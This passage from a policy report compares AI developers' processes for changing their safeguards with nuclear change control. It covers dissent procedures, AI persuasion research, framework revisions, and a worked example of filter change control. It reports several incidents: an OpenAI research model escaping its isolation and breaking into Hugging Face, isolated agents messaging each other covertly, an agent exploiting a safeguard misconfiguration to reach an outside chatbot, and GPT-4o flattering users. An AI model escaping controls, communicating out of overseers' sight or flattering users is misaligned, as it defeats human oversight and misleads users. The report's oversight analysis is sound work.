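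However, the opponent has to know something useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI models as judges of answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The share of wrong answers the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. If the same holds for safety reviews, an organisation could get most of the benefit from one good written critique, which takes much less work than a staged debate.

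Judges can also side with the wrong debater. In an experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the debater on the wrong side exploited a common bias in human reasoning. Of the judges who didn't base their decision on inconsistencies in the debaters' stories, 63 percent sided with that debater. Only two of the eight who did made the same mistake, but eight people are far too few to establish a difference. Judges who mentioned bias in explaining their decision did no better than the rest.

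Having several reviewers vote may help. In the 2026 experiment on technologies, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent when several people judged each debate and the researchers combined their votes using weights. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, minority members who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. Collecting reviewers' written opinions before they meet is therefore safer.

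In the three experiments in the table, every question had a correct answer, and one of the two opposed advisers always argued for it. But in a safety review, both sides may miss the important fact. At Flixborough, for example, an opponent hired to criticise the bypass might have spent the whole review arguing about the cracked reactor. Two copies of one AI model are especially likely to miss the same thing. The method is also still experimental, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using such a protocol in production.

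### Protected dissent at the NRC

Organisations can also give their own staff a formal way to object. At the NRC, an employee who disagrees with a document still under review can file a non-concurrence, and one who disagrees with an established agency position can file a differing professional opinion. Managers must consider and respond to either. NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, a poster for staff, encourages employees and contractors to raise their views "without fear of reprisal".

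A non-concurrence can bring a disagreement to the people who make the decision. In one paper to the commissioners on changes to NRC inspections, the staff recorded that they had considered an alternative view from a colleague who had not concurred. The signed fax that Thiokol sent before the Challenger launch contained no record of a dissenting view.

The procedures were slow. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), a non-concurrence historically took 59 business days, and the target for a differing professional opinion was 135 business days, or more than six months. The NRC (2023) had already introduced a "rapid resolution process" for differing professional opinions. In October 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which advocates for advanced reactors, recommended faster handling and ways to settle disputes without escalating them. Congress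 had also told the agency to make delays proportionate to the safety significance of the objection.

In March 2026 the NRC cut the targets to between 11 and 15 business days for a non-concurrence and between 11 and 21 for a differing professional opinion. Staff handling an objection now work on nothing else until they finish. They first rank it by safety significance with a new screening tool and check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue. Two trial cases took 7.5 days on average.

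Dissent can be more effective when it is resolved quickly. At Davis-Besse the NRC dropped its shutdown order within about two weeks of drafting it, and an objection that took six months to resolve would have been settled long after the plant had shut down anyway. Having staff work on one thing at a time is also a sensible way to save time, because it needn't make the review less thorough.

The screening tool is harder to assess. People often disagree about a decision because they disagree about how dangerous it is. If the tool relies on the majority's estimate of the danger, it will rank lowest the objections of people who think that estimate is wrong. Everyone at the Davis-Besse meeting agreed that the plant was unlikely to lose a nozzle before February, so an objection might have ranked low. The check for earlier decisions could similarly screen out an old warning that has new evidence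 behind it. NASA had considered O-ring damage many times by January 1986, but it had never considered a launch in such cold weather.

The larger weakness is that few people object formally. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and receives about ten formal objections at most. Staff may be settling most disagreements informally, as the agency encourages them to, or they may be keeping quiet. An advocate doesn't have to defeat a dissenter's argument if he can convince her that objecting isn't worth the trouble. The three dissenters at Davis-Besse decided not to file a formal objection. A rule requiring every reviewer to write down her opinion, including any doubts, would have recorded their view without making them start a dispute.

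### Written records and later audit

A written record lets someone with no stake in the decision check it later, and reviewers may be more careful if they expect this. Psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that people think more self-critically if they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. If they learn this only after committing themselves, they tend to look for justifications. The NRC wrote its full reasons for the Davis-Besse delay a year afterwards, when people are more likely to defend a decision than to question it.

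Audits depend on what the record contains and how many records auditors read. In Gujarat, inspectors could return to a chimney and measure it again, but an auditor of a safety review often has only the documents the advocate supplied, and a selective advocate will have left out the unfavourable ones. The auditor therefore needs the original test results and the options the company rejected. Choosing cases at random also helps, because nobody can then predict which proposals will be audited.

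The NRC's own reforms may now face such an audit. In a September 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the agency for every formal dissent that staff had filed against the changes ordered by President Trump, which cover 47 regulations, and for management's responses. They also asked what results would lead the agency to restore a requirement it had removed. Ideally, the NRC would have answered this before making the changes, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a threshold it has already met.

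### When the advocate is an AI

An AI system can overwhelm a reviewer with arguments more easily than a person can, because it can produce them with almost no effort. The largest persuasion experiments suggest that much of AI's persuasiveness comes from the quantity of its arguments.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published three such experiments in *Science* in December 2025, under the title *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. The experiments tested how far 19 AI models could shift the views of almost 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. The version optimised most heavily for persuasion moved people by about 16 points on average, and moved those who had initially disagreed by 26 points.

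Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The most successful instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When GPT-4o followed that instruction, for example, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones, because a model that has to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones, while the listener has no time to check them.

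A study in *Nature* the same month, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested models that argued for candidates in real elections. In the United States, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters toward her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by around 10 points. The models became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

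*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites 2026 studies in which AI models changed political opinions as effectively as professional political consultants and expert debaters. The paper's own four experiments tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Participants answered tricky questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. On the first four of these, some participants had an assistant that was always right and others had one that was always wrong.

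Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned quickly, trusting the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the reliable one 38 percent, though the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Participants also trusted the AI more than human advisers, by 83 percent to 65 percent. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

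### From political opinions to safety reviews

None of these experiments tested engineers reviewing a safety proposal, and the effect sizes probably don't carry over. Many political questions have no correct answer, and a participant in an online study loses nothing by moving 16 points on a scale. A safety reviewer knows the subject, can take days, can ask for data and has to sign her name. Some evidence suggests these differences would help. Jones and colleagues found that true claims had an advantage over false ones only among participants who were already very confident in their answer, and that people who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted persuasion best.

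The methods of persuasion are more likely to carry over. An expert who receives a proposal with 200 factual claims can't check them all, just as a voter can't check 20 in ten minutes. She also seldom gets the feedback that made participants more cautious. If she wrongly approves a weaker misuse filter, nothing may happen for years, or the harm may never be traced to her decision. Thiokol's managers and the NRC's staff were experts too, and they changed their minds without any persuasion from a machine.

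Even a small effect could matter in a close case. Suppose reviewers approve a change only when they are at least 90 percent confident it is safe, and the evidence alone would make them 85 percent confident. An advocate then needs to raise their confidence by only five points. Advocates can also revise a rejected proposal and resubmit it. If each version had an independent 10 percent chance of approval, at least one of ten would be approved about 65 percent of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, but an AI system can easily write ten versions. Unless the organisation counts them, the reviewer may see only the last.

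Some protections work better than others against this kind of advocate. A longer argument doesn't make a numerical criterion easier to meet. Independence from the company's budget protects a reviewer from pressure, but not from a persuasive document. The volume of claims may overwhelm a human opponent as well as the reviewer, so she may need her own AI system, and its advice will also need checking.

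### AI models as reviewers

A developer might also use AI models to review the proposals. They can already help where an answer can be checked, as in the programming problems that Elasky and colleagues used. But much of a safety review involves judging whether a planned test would provide the information needed, which is a different skill.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured something close to this skill. Ten AI safety researchers scored model-written research proposals, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one of the two. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60 percent of the time, and the other models did about as well as chance.

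With so few pairs, each score could be off by about 10 points, so the ranking of the models means little. The experts' preferences are also an imperfect standard. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. They agreed only 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals, and agreement reached 68 percent only for judgements they felt strongly about afterwards. The benchmark then kept the clearest cases. When comparing two ordinary proposals, experienced people may do little better than the models, and a confident advocate is most likely to sway them in those cases.

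The models made systematic mistakes that an advocate could exploit. Each proposal answered a question about a research problem, and the models gave too much weight to how well it did so, even though they had the same instructions as the human researchers not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues found that when both proposals answered the same question, the models did 17 points better if they couldn't see the question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed some models' estimates by up to 25 points. So whoever writes the question and arranges the documents may influence an AI reviewer without making any false claims.

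This skill does not seem to come with general ability. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A new model may therefore write much better proposals than last year's model but be no better at judging them.

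## How AI developers approve changes to their safeguards now

AI developers have two kinds of safeguards. The first is written commitments, chiefly safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes which risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches certain levels of ability. The second is deployed safeguards, such as system prompts, misuse filters, monitors and release tests. A company's leaders can rewrite its framework, and its staff can alter most of its deployed safeguards. New laws require developers to explain some changes to their frameworks, usually after making them, but nobody outside the company has to approve the changes.

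### Who may rewrite a safety framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the most detailed rule for approving changes of the three large frameworks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy day to day, propose a change. The board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record how it differs from the old one.

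Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Under the April 2025 edition, changes to the framework go through the same process. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework names the councils that approve a response when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability, but names no one who must approve changes to the framework itself.

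| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a change | Board | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee | Not specified |
| Who must be consulted | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |
| What the company publishes | New version and a list of differences | New version and a change log | New version |
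| Must it give a reason? | Not explicitly, though it usually does | Only in one case: it must publicly acknowledge lowering safeguards because a competitor has | No |
| Advance notice to the public | None required | None required | None required |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and approves decisions about models under it. The officer can therefore both apply a limit and propose changing it, but any change needs the board's agreement.

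### Commitments that developers have loosened

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. One purpose of the standard is to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without any filters. The old version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that Anthropic had to be able to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote.

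Anthropic explained that the danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded model. This was less likely to happen through theft than through a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards. Few employees could steal the weights, so employees added little to the risk.

Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the company had quietly weakened its standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. He also doubted that the change was minor, because outsiders couldn't tell how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks may well be right, but it would have been just as right six months earlier, when no release was imminent. Anthropic also didn't state in the change log whether it could have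 met the old standard.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would not promise to follow alone. The company still commits to delaying its most capable models in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

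Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace of AI development and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of the company's failings by Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group. The list includes the rewrite, and Calvin wrote that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

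The argument about competitors is serious, and it is better for a company to change a rule before a decision depends on it, but Anthropic may not have fully done so. Two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that its latest model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that it was becoming hard to rule out that it had, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

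The rewrite also introduced stricter duties. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those of its competitors. A nuclear plant would have to assess each of these changes separately, but an outsider would struggle to list the changes Anthropic made. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions, but for this one it published only the new text and a post explaining its thinking.

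The change log for the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework was incomplete. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that it didn't mention that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (versions trained further for a particular purpose). The new edition also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, because OpenAI intended to manage it through other policies.

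A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new legal requirements, covered harmful manipulation, though OpenAI was only beginning to work out how to assess it. The European Union's code of practice requires developers to assess the risk of manipulation, so an outside rule had restored part of what OpenAI had removed on its own authority.

### Changing the test

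A developer can also keep a commitment and change the test that triggers it. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the overall rate of progress in the field. In July 2026 Anthropic settled an ambiguity in this definition by deciding that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools.

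Suppose that AI development normally improves ninefold a year by some measure, but would now have slowed to threefold without AI tools. By Anthropic's method, the tools double the rate of progress, because ninefold improvement would otherwise take two years. The threshold is still not crossed, because progress is no faster than it was before the slowdown.

Anthropic argued, coherently, that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration and that a steady rate gives no strong reason to expect such acceleration. The definition also determines when some of Anthropic's strictest duties apply, including an outside review of any risk report from which it has cut important information, so a narrower definition postpones those duties. A nuclear plant would usually need the NRC's approval for a comparable change to its calculations.

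The policy's wording can matter in practice. Anthropic activated part of the policy shortly before its November 2026 stock market flotation, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

Tests have also changed without a change to the policy. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the tasks its policy specified for measuring how well a model works unsupervised, although the policy could be read as requiring a revision first. It believed the new tasks gave stronger evidence. The next version of the policy no longer fixed the tests in advance, because Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Nuclear plants have complained of much the same difficulty with their approved methods.

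### Grok's system prompt, May 2025

Deployed safeguards are much easier to change than frameworks. On 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot that the AI company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

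xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to add checks so that employees could not alter a prompt without review, and to have a team monitoring Grok's answers around the clock. The second promise was the most important for preventing a repeat. The company already had a rule requiring review, but an unreviewed prompt could still go live. Software can enforce such a rule by refusing to release a new prompt until a second person has approved it.

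xAI had already had a warning. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, the company's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. That employee was apparently a sincere advocate who had nobody to persuade.

Publishing the prompts gave outsiders a baseline to compare with later versions, but an incomplete one. On 7 July, an update to other code that fed into Grok unexpectedly reactivated old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI said the underlying model had not changed. Anyone reviewing only the published prompt could have missed the instructions that caused these posts.

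### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

xAI's staff had skipped a review in May, but OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, went through one. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and soon found that it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous, particularly for people's mental health.

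On 2 May, the company published an account of how it had approved the update. Automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company weighed the unease of these few testers against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

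Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers could not quantify their concern, and their opponents' numbers did not measure it. The user trial may even have favoured the fault, since people often like being flattered. OpenAI also thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused part of the problem. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

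OpenAI altered the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its approval rules so that staff would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a release even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the effects to be small.

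These reforms were sensible because they shifted the burden of proof back to the people who wanted to release. They don't specify how much unease is enough to hold back a release, so a product team can still argue that a tester's concern is too vague. They also leave the decision with the company, which loses users if it falls behind. The old rule's failure at least became public within two days, whereas a weakened misuse filter probably wouldn't fail so quickly or visibly.

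### OpenAI's reviews between stages

By 2026 OpenAI was worried about what its models might do before they were released. In July, during a cybersecurity test, one of its research models escaped the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It got out through an internal service that supplied software packages. Separate AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had also used that service to exchange messages. The controls depended on this ordinary internal service, which a change control procedure limited to components labelled as safeguards would not have covered.

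OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the controls it tightened afterwards. A summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), sets out three stages in a model's life. Before a model moves to the next stage, both it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

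| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards | Checks before a model enters the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | None in the three-stage scheme, since this is where models start |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code | The model's own training, filters and monitoring | Tests of whether it evades restrictions and how easily staff can monitor it |
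| Public release | Customers' tasks and systems | As for staff use, plus investigation of misuse afterwards | Wider safety tests with published results, and outside testing of the most capable models |

OpenAI regards letting its staff use a model as a major increase in risk, because the model can then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. To test a model for staff use, OpenAI replays records of real programming work to see how the model would have behaved. It also applies the same filters against biological and cyber misuse that it uses for the public, and monitors everything the model does.

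In September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a mistake in the settings of one of its safeguards, the system that looks up internet addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

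OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure excludes the time people take to decide on the order, which seems to have caused most of the delay in September. OpenAI has also made the halt automatic if a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Because this criterion is fixed in advance, nobody has to persuade others to halt the model when it is met.

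OpenAI eventually wants a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for each major training run. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. A safety case would give later reviewers a definite baseline for judging a changed safeguard.

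Under OpenAI's three-stage scheme, these reviews apply when a model moves to a new stage, but a safeguard can also change while the model stays in the same stage. For example, the scheme would not trigger a review if staff relaxed a biological misuse filter six months after release. OpenAI may well have other internal checks on its filters.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most heavily trained models. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to announce the change beforehand or ask for permission.

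The law binds a company to its promises until the company changes them. If the California rule had applied when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard, the company could lawfully have published its justification three weeks after releasing Claude Opus 4.

Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, and it imposes a similar duty to publish and justify material changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could establish whether a developer followed its framework, and might notice if the published justification for a change left something out. But an audit in 2028 would come too late to influence a change made a year earlier.

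The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, though signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. When signatories update their framework, they must include a change log explaining how and why they changed it, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. The office doesn't have to approve the update. The code comes closer to requiring advance review when a signatory changes a model already on sale. If the change is deliberate and undermines the signatory's earlier case for the model's safety, the signatory must complete a new risk assessment before making the changed version available.

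Developers have some choice over which document these duties cover. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a separate compliance framework, which Calvin complained has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. OpenAI made a similar separation in May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while its Frontier Governance Framework explains how it meets legal requirements. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework.

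Keeping two documents is reasonable, because a company may promise more than the law requires and not want a court to enforce every detail. But the duty to justify a change probably applies only to the legal document. If so, a developer could drop a stricter voluntary promise without having to explain why under California law. Anthropic and OpenAI have generally explained such changes anyway, though not always fully.

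### How close this comes to change control

Anthropic's risk report, which describes the safeguards in place on a certain date, is the nearest thing to a baseline. The company must keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. This resembles the periodic reports that nuclear plants send the NRC, though Anthropic reports much more often. OpenAI's written baseline is out of date for its models. In August 2026 the company called its original Preparedness Framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for AI that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

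For safeguards already in use, developers have no real equivalent of the approval threshold. Under its policy, Anthropic should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, but the policy does not define a significant increase or require outside approval for one. Small changes could also add up. If each risk report covered changes that let 5 percent more dangerous requests past a filter, and Anthropic considered each increase insignificant, about 48 percent more would get through after eight reports. Anthropic also has to assess the total remaining risk each time, which might reveal the trend if somebody compared the latest figures with the first.

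Anthropic's policy also exempts trusted users from some of its filters. Each exemption removes a safeguard for that user, and staff who grant many of them could come to approve them as routinely as standard changes in ordinary software. The exemptions are valuable to legitimate biologists, and having the board review every one would be excessive, but someone should keep count of them.

No regulator approves changes to these safeguards. The most independent body with the power to refuse seems to be the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. His testimony suggests that the committee uses its power in practice, but it concerns model releases, not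 changes to safeguards.

Outside assessors have recently gained much better access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic has begun a similar arrangement, and Amodei (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Embedded assessors could ask the engineers who changed a filter why they changed it. The assessors' role is to evaluate, not to approve, but a company would find it harder to leave an awkward test result out of its explanation for a change.

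Records are the strongest part of the current arrangements. Anthropic keeps a public history of its framework, with reasons for most changes. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and deadline of each completed or altered safety goal, so outsiders can check whether the company made a goal easier before declaring success. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes to the policy since the previous report, including the narrower research threshold. It also includes a review by Claude of the report's misalignment assessment. That review might catch errors, but it cannot count as independent because the assessment covers Claude models.

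Anthropic also commissions an outside review roughly once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not assess whether the results were safe. Anthropic would pass after weakening a rule if the right people proposed the change, the board approved it after consulting the trust, and the company recorded the difference on time.

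## A change-control procedure for AI safeguards, worked through

AI developers' safety frameworks give no clear test of when a team may alter a working filter or monitor on its own authority. A developer could build such a test by adapting the nuclear rule and borrowing from the procedures for aircraft and medical devices. Most of the nuclear rule transfers reasonably well, but its list of known accidents and its reliance on a regulator are the hardest parts to transfer.

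### The baseline

A baseline for AI safeguards has to describe the whole system they protect. It should list the model version, the system prompt, each filter and its settings, the tools the model can use, and the users exempt from filtering. It should also include the latest test results, the limits those results must stay within, and a description of the tests. San Onofre's baseline did not describe a method for the flow calculation that later proved wrong.

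Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the six outside reviewers could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and filters. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. If DeepMind later gave the model a new tool or a new group of users, outsiders would not know whether the original argument still applied. The reviewers called the case unusually explicit compared with most public ones, so other developers' baselines are probably no clearer.

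### What counts as a change

The NRC's definition of a change includes additions and removals as well as modifications. An AI version could cover any addition, removal or alteration that affects what a safeguard does, how it does it, or the test that shows it works. A reworded system prompt, a new filter threshold or a different set of test questions would count. The definition should also cover changes to ordinary equipment that a safeguard depends on, such as the internal service through which OpenAI's research model reached the internet.

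Some events make a baseline out of date even though nobody has changed the system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes change control for AI-driven robots, counts incidents and newly discovered hazards as changes, along with more obvious ones such as retraining a model or replacing a sensor. A misuse filter needs the same treatment, because once somebody publishes a jailbreak that defeats it, its earlier test results no longer describe how well it works.

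### Screening

For each change, the team should ask whether it could make any safeguard work less well, and send it to full evaluation unless they can rule this out. The release system can compare each new version with the baseline and block any that alters a listed item without a screening record. It won't detect every indirect effect, such as a faster chatbot leaving a monitor too little time to check each answer, so a person still has to look for those.

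Nuclear plants don't report the changes they screen out. An AI developer can improve on this with little extra work by logging every screening decision and having an auditor check a random sample.

### The eight criteria, rewritten

When a change needs a full evaluation, the team tests the system before and after the change, using the same method. The team then answers eight questions, and if any answer is yes, the change goes to an independent reviewer. As in the nuclear rule, a minimal increase does not count as a yes on the first four questions.

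| A nuclear plant asks whether the change would | An AI developer would ask whether it would | How well the criterion transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make a known accident more frequent | Make a known kind of misuse or unauthorised action more frequent | **No good equivalent:** developers don't know how many people attempt misuse |
| 2. Make a malfunction more likely | Raise the share of dangerous requests or actions that a safeguard misses | Well |
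| 3. Increase the dose from a known accident | Increase the harm from a known kind of misuse | **No good equivalent:** harm has no agreed unit or legal limit |
| 4. Increase the dose from a malfunction | Make a safeguard's failure harder to notice or slower to correct | Partly: developers can measure the delay but not the harm |
| 5. Create a new type of accident | Create a kind of harm that the safety case does not cover | **No good equivalent:** nobody has a complete list of what a model can do |
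| 6. Create a malfunction with a new result | Make a safeguard fail in a new way, such as letting everything through when overloaded | Fairly well |
| 7. Exceed or alter a barrier's design limit | Exceed or alter a fixed limit, such as the highest permitted miss rate | Well, once the developer has set a limit |
| 8. Depart from a method of evaluation | Change the test set, the grading, or how testers attack the system | Well, though AI tests need frequent updating |

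For the three criteria without a good equivalent, a developer could answer in words and count "we can't tell" as a yes. This has some precedent, since the NRC accepts engineers' judgement on accident frequency. But a team can rarely rule out a new kind of harm from a new model or tool, so the fifth criterion would send nearly every such change to review. The developer could reduce that workload by limiting the question to a list of abilities it already tests for, but it would then miss any harm that isn't on the list.

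### An invented example: a filter for biology questions

Suppose biologists complain that a company's misuse filter blocks legitimate questions, and the team responsible proposes raising its blocking threshold. The figures in this example are invented. In the company's test, the existing filter misses 4 percent of dangerous requests, and the proposed one would miss 5 percent. The company has set a fixed limit of 10 percent for missed requests.

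The company borrows the test used for radiation dose at nuclear plants, under which a team may use up a tenth of the remaining margin without asking. The existing filter is 6 points below the limit, so the team may approve an increase of up to 0.6 points. It wants an increase of 1 point, so the change goes to an independent reviewer. The change may still be worthwhile, since the new rate is only half the limit and the benefit to biologists may be large. But the number of dangerous requests that get through would rise by a quarter, and someone who hasn't spent months reading complaints from biologists should decide whether the benefit justifies that.

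If the test contains 1,000 dangerous requests, the new threshold lets through ten more than the old one. The reviewer can read all ten. They might be vague questions answered in any textbook, or three of them might be about making a virus spread more easily. She can also ask whether the team considered alternatives, such as a second check on borderline requests or an exemption for biologists whose identity the company has verified.

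The company should also fix the size of the test beforehand, because otherwise a team could keep drawing small samples until one came in under the threshold. By chance, another 1,000 requests could easily have produced between 5 and 18 extra misses, or 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the bottom of that range is within the team's allowance. With 5,000 requests and the same rate of extra misses, the range would narrow to about 0.7 to 1.3 points. With only 200 requests, the allowance would be about one extra miss.

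Copying the nuclear rule exactly would also let the team avoid independent review by splitting its proposal into two half-point steps. The first, from 4 to 4.5 percent, is within the allowance of 0.6. The margin is then 5.5 points and the allowance 0.55, so the second step, to 5 percent, passes as well. The nuclear rule allows this because its baseline moves with each change. The company can prevent it by adding up all increases since the last independent approval, much as the FAA does with successive increases in an aircraft's weight.

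### The new test set

Suppose the team also replaced the test set because it considered the old one outdated. On the new set, the proposed filter misses 3.5 percent of dangerous requests. The team reports that the miss rate has fallen from 4 to 3.5 percent and that the change needs no outside approval.

| | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
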